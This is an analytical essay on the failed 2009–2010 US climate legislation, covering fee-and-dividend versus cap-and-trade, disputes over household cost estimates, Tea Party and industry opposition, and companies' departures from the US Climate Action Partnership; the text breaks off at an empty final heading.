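Hansen wanted the government to charge fossil fuel companies a steadily rising fee at the mine, wellhead or port, and to pay all the money back to the public in equal monthly shares. He called this fee-and-dividend. In *Guest Post by Jim Hansen*, Hansen (2009) calculated that when the fee reached $115 a tonne, or about $1 on a gallon of gasoline, each adult would receive $2,000 to $3,000 a year. People who used less fossil energy than average would receive more than the fee cost them.

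The economist Paul Krugman replied to Hansen in the *New York Times* in December 2009, within hours of Hansen's op-ed. In *Unhelpful Hansen* (2009), he argued that a cap gives each polluter the same reason to cut emissions as a fee does, even when the government hands out allowances free. He thought Congress had a real chance of passing a cap within a year or two and no chance of passing a carbon tax. He wrote that the cap would not be enough at first but "can be made increasingly effective over time."

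Hansen and Krugman also disagreed about individual effort. If a family under a cap insulates its house and burns less fuel, it frees an allowance that somebody else can use, so total emissions stay the same, whereas under a fee they fall. Krugman replied that under a cap, others also have to make up the shortfall when some people do less than expected. By April 2010 he had acknowledged Hansen's point, according to the Carbon Tax Center's *Krugman on Building a Green Economy* (2010). He still defended free allowances as a way to compensate groups that would otherwise fight the law.

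In *The People vs. Cap-and-Tax* (2010), Hansen accepted that a cap and a fee are equivalent in theory. He objected that a cap is complicated and that lobbyists benefit from complicated laws, whereas a fee requires setting only one number and everyone can see where the money goes. He also thought there was no chance that China would accept a cap, but that it had good reasons of its own to tax coal.

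Hansen compared a bill that had been through committee with a proposal that had not. Stavins's objection that lobbying would fill a carbon tax with exemptions also applied to the fee. China opened a national carbon market in 2021, but it limited emissions per unit of output rather than total emissions. Krugman's forecast that a cap could pass was no more accurate, as Congress did not enact one.

Romm began as a critic and became one of the bill's main defenders. In January 2009 he wrote in ThinkProgress that the Blueprint, as an opening offer, was "unilateral disarmament", and that no serious group should endorse a final bill with more than about 5 percent offsets. Six months later he answered Hansen in HuffPost's *NASA's James Hansen Recycles Myths in His Pointless Attack on U.S. Climate Action*. He conceded that the 2020 target was "inarguably too weak" but blamed the Bush administration's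 eight years of inaction. A law that started in 2012 could not produce the equivalent of a 40 percent cut by 2020.

Romm changed sides even though the bill stayed close to the Blueprint on both points he disliked. After further research, he had decided that offsets would not severely weaken the targets. He also valued the bill's money for tropical forests and the much deeper cuts it required after 2020.

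### The case for public investment

The Breakthrough Institute criticized relying on a carbon price. A coal plant emits roughly a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so the $16 price that the EPA projected for 2020 would have added about 1.6 cents to a kilowatt-hour of coal power. Solar power cost several times as much as coal power in 2009, so 1.6 cents would not have closed the gap. A price high enough to close it would have been very hard to get through Congress.

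The institute wanted the government to make clean energy cheaper instead. Breakthrough Institute's *A CLEAR Look at the Cantwell-Collins Climate Bill, Part 1* (2009) estimated that this would require $30 billion to $80 billion a year in public investment, including at least $15 billion for research and development. Hansen opposed spending any of the revenue from his fee this way because he thought Congress invested badly. Breakthrough would not have accepted a bill written to satisfy him, and Greenpeace might have rejected a bill written to satisfy either of them if it lacked a strict enough target.

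The 2022 climate law, which subsidized clean energy and passed through reconciliation, suggests that Breakthrough was right about what could pass. But in July 2025 a Republican Congress used reconciliation to end many of the subsidies early, so relying on subsidies did not protect the policy from a later majority.

### The Cantwell-Collins bill

The Senate bill closest to Hansen's plan was the CLEAR Act, a cap-and-dividend bill that Cantwell and Collins introduced in December 2009. C2ES's *Summary of the Carbon Limits and Energy for America’s Renewal (CLEAR) Act* describes a cap on the companies that produce or import fossil fuels. They would buy every permit at monthly auctions, for between $7 and $21 a tonne in 2012. Three-quarters of the money would go to legal residents as equal, untaxed dividends, and the rest to a clean energy fund.

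A family's gain or loss would depend on how much carbon it was responsible for. Americans emitted roughly 6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from fossil fuels, or about 20 tonnes each. At $21 a tonne the auctions would raise $126 billion. Three-quarters of that, shared among 300 million people, comes to $315 each, or $1,260 for a family of four.

If fuel companies passed on the whole cost, a family responsible for 48 tonnes, counting the fuel used to make the things it buys, would pay $1,008 more in prices and end the year $252 ahead after receiving its dividend. A family responsible for the average of 80 tonnes would pay $1,680 more and lose $420 overall. Each would save $21 for every tonne it cut, because the dividend does not depend on how much a family emits.

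The break-even point is 60 tonnes, three-quarters of the average, because the government keeps a quarter of the money. The sponsors claimed that about 80 percent of households would be fully compensated. For that to be true, the other 20 percent, together with governments and exporters, had to account for at least 40 percent of emissions. That is possible, since rich households use much more energy than poor ones, but the claim leaves little room for error.

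The Collins-Cantwell bill attracted groups that had not been part of USCAP. *Senators Collins, Cantwell Propose Carbon Auction*, from Senator Susan Collins's office, lists among its supporters Public Citizen, MoveOn and AARP, the large lobby for older Americans. The bill allowed no offsets for meeting the cap, and only fuel companies could buy at the auctions.

Its cap was nevertheless mild. The limit would stay flat until 2014 and fall by 0.25 percent in 2015, with the annual cut growing by 0.25 percentage points each year after that. By 2020 the limit would be only about 5 percent below its 2012 level. The sponsors promised a cut of 20 percent from 2005, and planned to get much of the difference by spending the clean energy fund on farms, forests and other greenhouse gases. The government would sell extra permits if the price reached its ceiling, a safety valve that USCAP's environmental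 members had worked to keep out of the Blueprint. Hansen liked the bill's dividend but wanted a fee instead of a cap, partly so that businesses could predict the price.

### Do dividends win public support?

Supporters of dividends expected voters to defend a policy that paid them every month. Nobody could test this in 2009, but Switzerland and Canada have since provided some evidence. Switzerland has charged a levy on heating fuels since 2008 and returns much of the money to residents by reducing their health insurance bills. In 2019, Canada's federal government began charging for carbon in provinces without an adequate system of their own, and it returned about 90 percent of the consumer charge to households.

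For *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing* (2022), Matto Mildenberger and colleagues surveyed people in Canada and Switzerland. In Canada they questioned the same people in five rounds, before and after the carbon tax began. Many respondents in both countries did not know they were getting a rebate, and those who knew tended to underestimate it. When the researchers told some respondents the true amount, support rose modestly in Switzerland. In Canada the information did not raise support and may have reduced it, especially among Conservative voters. Party loyalty was a better predictor of people's views of the rebate than the amount they received.

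The way governments paid the rebates may have been part of the problem. Swiss residents get theirs as a deduction on an insurance bill, and Canadians at first claimed theirs on their annual tax returns. In 2022 Canada switched to quarterly deposits, which were closer to what Hansen and Cantwell wanted, and it later renamed the payment to make its purpose clearer.

These changes did not save the charge. It rose from C$20 a tonne in 2019 to C$80 in 2024. High inflation made every price increase unpopular, and the Conservatives campaigned to "axe the tax." Most households still got back more than they paid directly. The Liberal Party had introduced the charge, but in March 2025 its new leader, Mark Carney, cut it to zero from 1 April.

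Carney ended the consumer charge, which paid dividends, but kept the separate carbon price for heavy industry. Under that system, a factory pays only for emissions above a standard for its industry. This protects companies in much the same way as the free allowances based on output in Waxman-Markey. One country's experience is limited evidence, and Canada's consumer charge did last through two national elections. Still, it seems unlikely on this evidence that checks of about $1,000 a year would have won 16 more votes in the Senate.

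### A weak law now or a strong law later

Two House Democrats with similar complaints about Waxman-Markey voted opposite ways. Dennis Kucinich of Ohio listed thirteen flaws and voted no. "Passing a weak bill today gives us weak environmental policy tomorrow," he said, according to E Magazine's *Taking Sides on the Climate Bill*. In a speech reprinted in the Carbon Tax Center's *Waxman-Markey Passes House (NYT)*, Lloyd Doggett of Texas told the House that he could not support the bill, but he then voted yes. He said that he wanted "a seat at the table" when Congress improved it, and that the arguments of global warming skeptics had helped change his mind.

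Europe's carbon market is the best example for Doggett's side. Governments gave out so many free allowances in its first phase that the price fell almost to zero in 2007. They later ended free allocation for most power plants, tightened the cap and withdrew surplus allowances, and in February 2023 the price passed €100 a tonne. But the European Union could make these changes without unanimous agreement among its members. In the United States, a stricter cap would probably have needed 60 votes in the Senate again.

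The Bush administration's failure to tighten the sulfur program's limits by rule supports Kucinich's view. To strengthen Waxman-Markey later, Congress would also have faced utilities, farmers and offset developers who had planned around the first version. Hansen thought the groups that wanted to pass a bill and improve it later were naive about who was driving the process.

Both sides tended to overlook that the 60-vote rule would also have protected the strict parts of the law. Waxman-Markey already scheduled stricter terms for later years, so a company that wanted to keep the 2012 terms would also have needed Congress to pass new legislation.

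Later emissions suggest that the critics were right about 2020 and the defenders had the better case about 2030. Without any national cap, US emissions in 2019 were about 12 percent below their 2005 level, mainly because cheap natural gas and renewable energy had displaced coal. The pandemic pushed the reduction past 17 percent the next year. A cap set at that level would have done little by then, especially with offsets. But in 2024 emissions were only about a fifth below 2005, and the bill would have required emissions from the sources it covered to be 42 percent below by 2030. The federal government has not since adopted a stronger limit on total emissions.

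### Did this opposition cost votes?

Very few House members voted against the bill because they thought it was not worth passing. Kucinich, Peter DeFazio of Oregon and Pete Stark of California opposed it from the left, while most of the 44 Democrats who voted no came from coal, farm or conservative districts. Still, a few more liberal defections would have defeated the bill. Inside Climate News' *Greenpeace Says ‘No’ to Climate Bill* quotes a Democratic congressman putting its support at exactly 218 votes, a bare majority, as Greenpeace was urging members to vote no.

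With a margin that small, ten liberal members could have bargained as Collin Peterson did for the farm states. He had votes to withhold and a short list of things he would accept in return. But Friends of the Earth asked for more than twice the bill's 2020 emissions cut, which Waxman could not offer without losing many more members than he gained. The League of Conservation Voters also threatened to withhold its endorsement from anyone who voted no, which mattered most to the liberals who might otherwise have held out for a stronger bill.

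Greenpeace complained that the bill became weaker between the committee and the floor, so its opposition had evidently given the negotiators little leverage. The Senate draft that Boxer and Kerry released in September was somewhat stricter, but Friends of the Earth still considered its target far too low, according to Hill Heat's *Friends of the Earth Issues Detailed Critique of Kerry-Boxer Clean Energy Jobs*. A senator who moved toward the critics could not expect them to support the resulting bill. There is also little sign that the critics lost the bill Senate votes, since Byrd, Landrieu and Ben Nelson, the three probable no votes among Democrats, were not holding out for a stricter cap.

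The critics may have done more harm by giving conservatives something to quote. Romm complained that Marc Morano, who ran a website attacking climate science, had made Hansen's July essay his top story. In January 2010 Hansen proposed "cap-and-tax" as the accurate name for the policy, the label Lindsey Graham was afraid of hearing on Fox News. However, the left put hardly any pressure on legislators in the Senate fight. Ruth Conniff, writing in Common Dreams (2010) about Ryan Lizza's account of the talks, noticed that the Tea Party was the only citizens' group in it that could frighten a senator.

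## The conservative case against "cap and tax" and how it was organized

Conservatives called the House bill "cap and tax," a fair description of its economics. A cap works mostly by making fossil fuels more expensive. Chamberlain argued in *Who Pays for Climate Policy?*, a Tax Foundation working paper, that a cap burdens households exactly as a similarly designed carbon tax would. Obama had admitted the effect on prices in January 2008, when he told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that electricity costs would "necessarily skyrocket" under his plan, and that a president who couldn't persuade people it was worth it would not get a law passed.

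### The argument against the bill

Martin Feldstein, a Harvard economist who had chaired Ronald Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers, made the most careful case against cap-and-trade in The Weekly Standard's *The Exploding Carbon Tax* (2009). He accepted the scientific consensus that carbon dioxide was warming the planet, but objected that Congress was about to pass a tax increase that would grow for forty years without another vote. Allowance prices would rise as the cap tightened, and the government would collect more of the money as free allocation ended, which future Congresses could then spend.

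Feldstein based his cost figure on an earlier CBO estimate that a 15 percent cut in emissions would raise a typical household's cost of living by $1,600 a year. A family of four earning $50,000 paid about $3,000 in income tax, so he compared the cap to raising that tax by half. He expected the cap to burden poorer families most, because the poorest fifth of households spent 21.4 percent of their income on carbon-based energy, while the richest fifth spent 4.1 percent.

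He also thought the bill had given up the main advantage of a cap, which is that a single price leads companies to make the cheapest cuts. Waxman and Markey had added a renewable electricity requirement and appliance standards, and any of these rules that changed what companies did would make them cut emissions at a higher cost. This may have mattered less than he thought. According to the Congressional Research Service, CBO expected that the electricity requirement would not change what companies did, though modelers at MIT thought it would raise costs in the early years.

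Feldstein proposed giving the permits directly to households, which would sell them to companies. This was close to the dividend that James Hansen and Maria Cantwell wanted, and it would have removed his objection about government revenue.

The argument about coal and factory towns was stronger than national averages could show. CBO conceded that unemployment would probably be concentrated among "relatively few households" and their communities, and that new clean energy jobs might be in other regions or require other skills. Its household estimates left these losses out. CBO also agreed that steelmakers and some other manufacturers would be at a disadvantage against foreign companies with no carbon limit. The sponsors had tried to offset that disadvantage with free allowances based on output. They had also set aside allowances to help laid-off workers such as coal miners, but only 0.5 percent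 of the total until 2022. The cap would not have started until 2012, after the worst of the recession, although unemployment was still around 8 percent that year.

Opponents also said the bill would barely affect the climate. *The Economic Consequences of Waxman-Markey* (Kreutzer, Loris and colleagues, 2009), a study for the conservative Heritage Foundation, estimated that it would reduce warming by 0.05°C by 2050 and 0.2°C by 2100. EPA answered with a different calculation, projecting greenhouse gas concentrations of 931 parts per million in 2100 without any policy, but only 457 if Congress passed the bill and the world also carried out a recent G8 agreement on emissions.

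These figures are compatible, because Heritage counted only American cuts and the EPA assumed that other countries would act too. The disagreement was over whether an American law would make other countries more likely to act. Feldstein called it naive to expect China and India to make major cuts without payment. In 2014 China announced, jointly with the United States, that its emissions would peak around 2030. The United States still had no national cap, but the EPA had proposed limits for power plants, so either side can cite the announcement as evidence.

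### Where the $3,100 figure came from

On 24 March 2009, a week before Waxman and Markey released their first draft, the House Republican Conference claimed that Obama was planning a "light switch tax" of $3,128 a year on every household. Its staff took a 2007 MIT study's estimate that a cap could raise $366 billion a year and divided it by 117 million households. John Reilly, an MIT economist who co-wrote the study, told the fact-checking site PolitiFact, "It's wrong in so many ways it's hard to begin" (Lane 2009, *GOP full of hot air about Obama's "light switch tax"*). He said he had explained the error when a House Republican caller asked him about it on 20 March.

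Reilly mainly objected that the $366 billion would change hands, not disappear. If a family pays $3,128 more for energy and gets $3,128 back in rebates, tax cuts or useful public services, it is no poorer. The country does lose the money and effort people spend on emitting less, such as by insulating a house or burning gas in a power plant instead of cheaper coal. Reilly first estimated this loss at $340 a year per family. Two weeks later he found what he called "a boneheaded mistake" in his spreadsheet and raised the figure to $800.

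The correction gave Republicans a chance to respond. The Washington Examiner's *Fuzzy Math* (2009), an article by John McCormack of *The Weekly Standard*, pointed out that by Reilly's logic Social Security taxes cost the average household nothing. Reilly more or less agreed, since those taxes are transfers too. McCormack also got him to say that if none of the revenue returned to households, the cost would be the $3,128 plus the $800, or more than $3,900. But Reilly said this would happen only if the government spent all the money on things of no use to anyone.

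McCormack was right that families care who gets the money. A coal-state household that pays higher bills so that Congress can fund a research center elsewhere would not consider its money returned. Reilly said he would not have minded the Republicans' number if they had used it to demand that the government send every household a check. John Boehner, the House Republican leader, instead insisted that Democrats did not intend to pay rebates, and he kept using the figure.

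The $3,128 figure was also far too high for Obama's plan, even if the government returned none of the revenue. His budget projected $645 billion from auctions over eight years, or about $80 billion a year. That is about $690 a year for each of the same 117 million households.

### Why the estimates differ

In June CBO estimated what the House committee's bill would cost in 2020, scaled to the size of the 2010 economy. The gross cost was $110 billion, or $890 per household, and 96 percent of it was the price of allowances and offsets. About $85 billion in allowance value would come back to Americans as customers, workers, shareholders and taxpayers, and other transfers would return nearly $3 billion more. That left a net cost of $22 billion, or $175 per household. About $14 billion of that would go abroad, for foreign offsets and programs such as forest protection.

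The effect on households varied widely around the average. The poorest fifth would gain $40 a year because of the bill's rebates. The middle fifth would lose $235, almost as much as the richest fifth, who would lose $245, and the second-richest fifth would lose $340. Feldstein's prediction about the poor no longer held once CBO counted the rebates, but the bill was a bad deal for the middle class compared with the rich.

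Senate Republicans responded in *Incomplete CBO Estimate Does Not Include All Costs of Cap-and-Trade* (2009) that supporters were using the $175 figure to deceive the public, and pointed to the $890 figure. CBO had already explained the same distinction to John Kerry on 12 June. Most of the $1,600 in its earlier estimate, which Feldstein used, was the value of allowances, and much of that value would return to households (CBO).

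| Estimate | Annual cost | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| House Republicans | $3,128 per household | All auction revenue, with none returned |
| Reilly, corrected | $800 per household | Cost to the economy, with revenue returned |
| CBO, gross | $890 per household | 2020, before returned allowance value |
| CBO, net | $175 per household | 2020, after returned allowance value |
| EPA, discounted | $80 to $111 per household | Average for 2010–2050, with revenue returned |
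| EPA, undiscounted | $912 to $1,287 per household | 2050 only, with revenue returned |
| Kreutzer and colleagues, energy bills | $829 per family of four | Average for 2012–2035 |
| Kreutzer and colleagues, including taxes | $4,609 per family of four | 2035 only |

The EPA's figure was the lowest partly because of discounting, which converts a future cost into the amount a person would have to set aside today to pay it. One of its models projected that the average household would lose $105 in 2020, $366 in 2030 and $1,287 in 2050. At 5 percent interest, a household could cover the 2050 loss by putting away $174 now. The EPA averaged the discounted amounts over forty years to get $111.

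Kreutzer and colleagues objected that a family in 2050 would pay the $1,287, not the $174. This was a fair complaint about supporters who told voters the bill would cost a postage stamp a day. But the EPA expected the average household's consumption to grow from about $92,000 in 2015 to $164,000 in 2050, so the $1,287 would be less than 1 percent of that household's consumption in 2050.

Heritage got its much larger numbers in several ways. It reported costs for a family of four, while the EPA's average household had 2.6 people. It treated the allowances as a tax and did not subtract what families would get back. It also emphasized 2035, the last year in its model. The average cost from 2012 to 2035, including taxes, was $2,979, according to a table in The Daily Signal, Heritage's news site.

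The assumptions about offsets also matter, though less in the early years. Heritage assumed companies could use offsets to exceed the cap by 15 percent each year. Applied to the bill's whole cap in 2020, that would be about 760 million tonnes, more than CBO expected. But that amount would shrink with the cap, while the bill's limit stayed at 2 billion tonnes.

Heritage projected that allowances would cost more than $120 a tonne by 2035. The EPA's prices for 2030 and 2050 imply about $34 for that year, or roughly $65 if companies could buy no foreign offsets. So offsets explain only part of the gap. Some of the rest is probably because Heritage's modelers made emissions meet each year's target separately instead of letting companies bank allowances for later.

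Heritage did find one real omission in CBO's $175 estimate. *CBO Grossly Underestimates Cost of Cap and Trade* (Kreutzer, Loris and Campbell 2009) pointed to a footnote saying that the estimate excluded the wider loss of economic output, which the paper put at $161 billion in 2020, or $1,870 for a family of four. CBO's later paper, *The Economic Effects of Legislation to Reduce Greenhouse-Gas Emissions*, estimated that the bill would reduce output by 0.25 to 0.75 percent in 2020 and by 1 to 3.5 percent in 2050. Heritage's loss for 2020 was probably a little under 1 percent of output, not far above the top of CBO's range.

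The Congressional Research Service compared seven studies and concluded that their household estimates mostly reflected "the philosophies and assumptions of the cases reviewed." But the evidence can rule out $3,128 as the bill's net cost to an average household, since even the EPA's highest undiscounted figure, for 2050, is less than half that amount.

### From a number to a campaign

Republicans used the figure widely before anyone had voted on a bill. On 31 March the party's House campaign committee issued a press release against vulnerable Democrats that claimed a cost of more than $3,000. The Environmental Defense Fund later reproduced the release to rebut it. The Republican National Committee asked donors whether they could afford another $260 a month in energy taxes, according to Gore's *Cap-and-Trade Cost Inflation* (FactCheck.org). A chain e-mail later claimed that CBO had put the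 cost at $6,800 for a family of four (PolitiFact). Rebutting these numbers was harder than repeating them because supporters had to explain the difference between gross and net costs.

Members of Congress went home for the August recess five weeks after the House vote. Skocpol describes older white protesters with homemade signs haranguing Democrats at normally sleepy town hall meetings. Health care was the larger issue at most of these meetings, but many of the Democrats had also just voted for the climate bill. Meanwhile, well-funded advertisements targeted the senators who would vote next. Bartosiewicz and Miley consider the failure to anticipate this reaction one of the environmental groups' main tactical errors.

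Americans for Prosperity, an advocacy group funded by the billionaire brothers Charles and David Koch, had been preparing for this fight since 2008. It sent a hot-air balloon around the country with a slogan about lost jobs and higher taxes, and it asked politicians to sign a "No Climate Tax" pledge to oppose any climate legislation that included "a net increase in government revenue." Read literally, the pledge allowed a carbon tax that returned all its revenue through cuts to other taxes, but few candidates wanted to explain that to primary voters.

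The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, planned its own "Energy Citizens" rallies in about twenty states during the recess. Greenpeace obtained and published a memo in which the institute's president, Jack Gerard, asked member companies to send their employees. The first rally, in Houston on 18 August, drew several thousand people, and energy companies had bused in many of them.

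In the worst case, Bonner & Associates, a lobbying contractor working for a coal industry coalition, sent at least a dozen forged letters to three House Democrats before the vote in June. Some appeared to come from a local branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organization, and from a Hispanic group in Virginia. The firm blamed a temporary employee. The coal coalition learned of the forgeries before the vote but did not tell the three Democrats until afterward. One of them, Tom Perriello of Virginia, voted for the bill anyway, and the other two voted no.

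### Local activism or money from above?

Supporters of the bill often dismissed the whole protest as "astroturf," meaning a paid, fake grassroots movement. The term fits the forged letters exactly and the Energy Citizens rallies fairly well, although oil workers who came on company buses may still have sincerely wanted to protect their jobs.

It fits the Tea Party much less well. Skocpol and Vanessa Williamson interviewed Tea Party members, attended their meetings and tallied about 900 local groups and their agendas for their book on the movement. They also studied the wealthy national organizations that tried to use these groups to push the Republican Party to the right. Skocpol reports that opposition to environmentalism and to action on global warming was a top concern for both local members and national funders.

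A funder can pay for a bus tour but would struggle to create hundreds of groups whose members keep attending meetings. The tally of groups is weaker evidence about August 2009, because Skocpol and Williamson did their research after that summer, by which time national organizations had been able to recruit and train local activists. A shared opinion also doesn't show who persuaded whom. Retired people on fixed incomes had their own reasons to dislike higher electricity bills, but they probably did not calculate a cost per household themselves.

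The sequence of events gives some help. Americans for Prosperity was touring against climate legislation in 2008, before the Tea Party existed, and nothing like the August protests followed. The crowds came after the bank bailouts, the recession, the stimulus and Obama's election. The national groups seem to have supplied the arguments, the pledge and some of the organizing, and they benefited from an anger they had not created. (How much opponents spent compared with the environmental groups is a separate question.)

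### How primaries disciplined Republicans

Skocpol argues that the opponents needed influence inside the Republican Party, where relatively few voters choose the nominees, and did not have to win over the general public.

McCain was the first important loss. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How the Tea Party and John McCain killed Planet Earth* quotes Ryan Lizza's account of how J. D. Hayworth, a radio host and former congressman, began considering a primary challenge while McCain was working on a bill with Lieberman. By the end of February 2009, McCain wanted to announce only a set of "principles." Three days before he and Lieberman were to present them, the two argued on the Senate floor, and Lieberman told an aide, "He can't do it this year."

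McCain was backing away just as the Tea Party held its first nationwide protests on 27 February. He was responding to conservative voters who were already there, although the newspaper blames the Tea Party in its headline. He beat Hayworth easily in August 2010, after spending about $20 million. He may have overestimated the danger, or his retreat may have removed it.

Lindsey Graham got a more direct warning in November 2009, when the Republican Party of Charleston County, South Carolina, censured him, partly for working with Kerry on climate. He was not up for reelection until 2014, and he stayed in the talks for another five months.

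Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, had voted against Waxman-Markey, but he accepted climate science and had proposed a carbon tax that would return its revenue through lower payroll taxes. That proposal was compatible with the wording of the Americans for Prosperity pledge. In June 2010 he lost a primary runoff to Trey Gowdy by about 71 percent to 29. Climate was one of several grievances against him. He had also voted for the bank bailout, opposed George W. Bush's troop increase in Iraq and told constituents to turn off the Fox News host Glenn Beck.

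Mike Castle of Delaware, one of the eight House Republicans who voted for the bill, was the favorite to win a Senate seat in 2010. In September he lost the primary to Christine O'Donnell, a Tea Party candidate, by 53 percent to 47, with fewer than 60,000 people voting. O'Donnell then lost the general election by a wide margin, so the party's activists had given up a likely Senate seat to defeat Castle.

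Castle's defeat came two months after Reid had abandoned the climate bill, so it can't have frightened anyone out of voting for it. Of the eight Republicans who voted yes, one left Congress to become secretary of the army and the other seven ran again in 2010, but only Castle lost a primary. Opposing climate regulation did not guarantee a primary win either. Lisa Murkowski led the attempt to overturn the EPA's endangerment finding in June 2010 and lost her primary to a Tea Party candidate in August, though she kept her seat as a write-in candidate.

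The risk from a single climate vote was therefore smaller than the famous defeats suggest. But a Republican senator in early 2010 could not know that, and had little reason to accept even a small risk for a bill that was many votes short. It was easier to oppose the bill, as Mark Kirk did. Kirk had voted for Waxman-Markey as a congressman from the Chicago suburbs, but in September 2009, while running for the Senate, he said he would vote against it there. He won both the Republican nomination and Obama's old seat.

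## Did the corporate allies hold?

USCAP's environmental members had expected business support to make a climate vote safer for Republicans like Kirk. That required the companies to keep supporting the bill while Congress rewrote it and its chances fell. Some had never fully committed to the bill, and three of the best-known companies left the coalition in February 2010.

### Why companies wanted a law

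In April 2007, in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the Supreme Court told the EPA to decide whether greenhouse gases endanger public health or welfare. If they do, the Clean Air Act requires the agency to limit them. In December 2009 the EPA issued an endangerment finding for six gases. The finding formally concerned vehicle emissions, but it also gave the agency a basis for regulating power plants and factories.

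Companies had good reasons to prefer a cap to EPA rules. The agency could order a utility to cut its emissions, but only Congress could give the utility billions of dollars in free allowances. A later president could rewrite EPA rules, which was a problem for a company planning a power plant that would run for forty years. Companies also wanted to avoid fifty state programs.

ConocoPhillips joined USCAP in the month of the ruling. The ten founding companies had joined earlier, so fear of the EPA cannot fully explain why companies joined. But the Court had agreed to hear the case in June 2006, a month before the members' staffs began meeting, and any large emitter would have known that the ruling might go against its interests.

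The threat of EPA rules could push companies to support a cap only if they thought the agency would act. Suppose a cap would cost a utility $60 million a year and EPA rules would cost it $150 million. If the utility sees a 50 percent chance that the rules will take effect, blocking the cap has an expected cost of $75 million, so it should support the cap. At a 30 percent chance, the expected cost falls to $45 million and the utility should oppose the cap.

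The cap would also have to replace the EPA's rules. If the agency had a 50 percent chance of adding rules that cost another $50 million, the law would cost the utility $85 million on average, and the utility would do better with no law.

### How the bills limited the EPA

Waxman and Markey's bill offered companies protection from some EPA regulation. It would have stopped the agency from using greenhouse gases' effect on the climate as grounds for setting national air-quality limits on them or requiring large plants to get permits for them. Boxer's draft kept the agency's authority. Kerry and Lieberman's proposal went further than the House bill in overriding both the EPA and the states.

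1Sky, a coalition of more than 600 youth, labor, ethnic and religious groups, turned against the Kerry-Lieberman bill because of its limits on the EPA. "That was our line in the sand," said Betsy Taylor, one of its founders. According to Bartosiewicz and Miley, the large environmental groups had asked grassroots organizations to be "good soldiers" while the large groups negotiated.

The sponsors offered to give up the EPA's authority only in exchange for a cap, so the agency kept its powers when the bill died. But they made the offer early. The House passed its bill more than five months before the endangerment finding, so companies already had a promise of protection when the threat of EPA regulation became more serious. Boxer tried to withdraw the promise, but her bill failed. By 2010 the sponsors had to offer more than the House had.

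Opponents could also try to remove the EPA's authority without accepting a cap, as Murkowski did in June 2010. The law firm newsletter Jenner & Block's *February 2010 Update* (2010) explained that a resolution of this kind also had to pass the House and get the president's signature. The EPA's authority was therefore fairly safe while Obama was in office, but a utility planning forty years ahead could not count on later presidents to veto such a resolution.

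Obama was not always eager to use the EPA's authority either. In 2011, under pressure from industry, he shelved tighter smog standards that the agency's scientists had recommended. A company could reasonably conclude that such pressure might delay or soften carbon rules too. In the example above, the utility stops supporting the cap once it puts the chance of EPA rules below 40 percent.

### Companies leave USCAP

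The insurer AIG left USCAP in February 2009, soon after the group published the Blueprint. The government had bailed AIG out, and a congressman asked whether taxpayers' money should pay for cap-and-trade lobbying, according to BusinessGreen. AIG's departure had little to do with the plan itself, unlike the oil companies' complaints.

In April 2009 Red Cavaney, a senior vice president of ConocoPhillips, told Waxman's committee that refiners might not be able to pass all their costs on to customers. Transport fuels produced roughly 2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so at the EPA's projected 2020 price of $16 a tonne, the allowances to cover them would have cost about $32 billion. The refiners' 2 percent of the free allowances would have been worth about $1.6 billion. To break even, they would have had to recover about 95 percent of the cost from customers.

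ConocoPhillips opposed the House bill because it wanted more free allowances for refineries. Refiners can usually pass on most of a cost that they all share, but foreign refineries would not have needed allowances for their own emissions, and Cavaney described refining as a low-margin business. Caterpillar withdrew its support on the day of the House vote, citing provisions that affected manufacturers. Both companies stayed in USCAP for almost eight more months, so the coalition was promoting a climate law while two of its members opposed the only bill that had passed either chamber.

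ConocoPhillips, Caterpillar and BP America left the partnership on 16 February 2010. ConocoPhillips (2010) said that the House bill and the Senate proposals hurt drivers, penalized American refineries and ignored natural gas, but that it still wanted a federal law with mandatory limits on emissions. AFP's *Companies leave US climate coalition* (2010) reports that BP's spokesman, Ronnie Chappell, blamed concessions to the coal industry. He expected those concessions to keep demand for natural gas flat or falling for 10 to 15 years.

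Chappell's complaint shows how concessions that helped get the bill through the House also gave BP a reason to leave USCAP. A gas-fired power plant emits roughly half as much carbon dioxide as a coal plant for the same amount of electricity, so a cap should have helped companies that sold gas. The free allowances and carbon capture subsidies that Boucher won for coal reduced that advantage.

BP and ConocoPhillips left the coalition but Shell stayed, according to Petroleum News' *BP, Conoco drop out of USCAP; Shell stays* (2010). The coalition played down the departures, saying in a statement quoted in *Oil majors go solo with emissions campaign* that its membership "changes periodically." Inside Climate News' *Oil Giants BP, ConocoPhillips Drop Out of US Climate Action Partnership* (2010) suggested that the remaining members might now be freer to take stronger positions.

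By that spring, however, the remaining members were hardly acting as a coalition. "On the Hill, we were lobbying completely separately," DuPont's Michael Parr told Bartosiewicz and Miley. He said the bill had become so complicated that DuPont could no longer work out what it would cost. This may have been a worse sign than the three resignations, because DuPont was a founding member and had helped write the plan.

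The departures came four weeks after Scott Brown's election and about two months after the endangerment finding. If companies had stayed in USCAP because they feared the EPA, the finding should have made them less willing to leave. Brown's victory may have mattered more, since it made a law less likely and a seat at the negotiations less valuable. But ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar had been unhappy since at least June 2009. Major oil companies were also negotiating with Kerry, Graham and Lieberman over the refiners' fee, so leaving USCAP did not mean giving up on a law.

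### Companies on both sides

In May 2009 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called Waxman-Markey "expensive, complicated, regulation-heavy, domestic-only legislation." PG&E, a founding member of USCAP, quit the Chamber that September over its efforts to put climate science "on trial," BusinessGreen reported. That month Duke left the coal industry coalition whose contractor had sent forged letters to House Democrats. Duke was also a member of USCAP, and the coalition had been campaigning against the bill based on USCAP's Blueprint.

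USCAP's three oil companies, BP, ConocoPhillips and Shell, all belonged to the American Petroleum Institute, which organized the Energy Citizens rallies. Membership does not prove that they agreed with the institute. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group, notes that associations, especially broad ones like the Chamber, often take climate positions that some of their members, or even their own boards, do not share.

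The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Tricks of the Trade* (2019) lists industry standards, economic services and shared information among the other benefits of joining a trade association. But associations rely on their members' political influence, so a company that stayed helped fund and legitimize the opposition. A Republican senator who heard from both USCAP and the Chamber could choose to believe the Chamber, and point out that some companies belonged to both.

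PG&E and Duke left, which was probably easier for them than it would have been for the oil companies, because electric utilities had the largest share of the free allowances and had helped write the formula for dividing them.

### Sincere, hedging or seeking an advantage?

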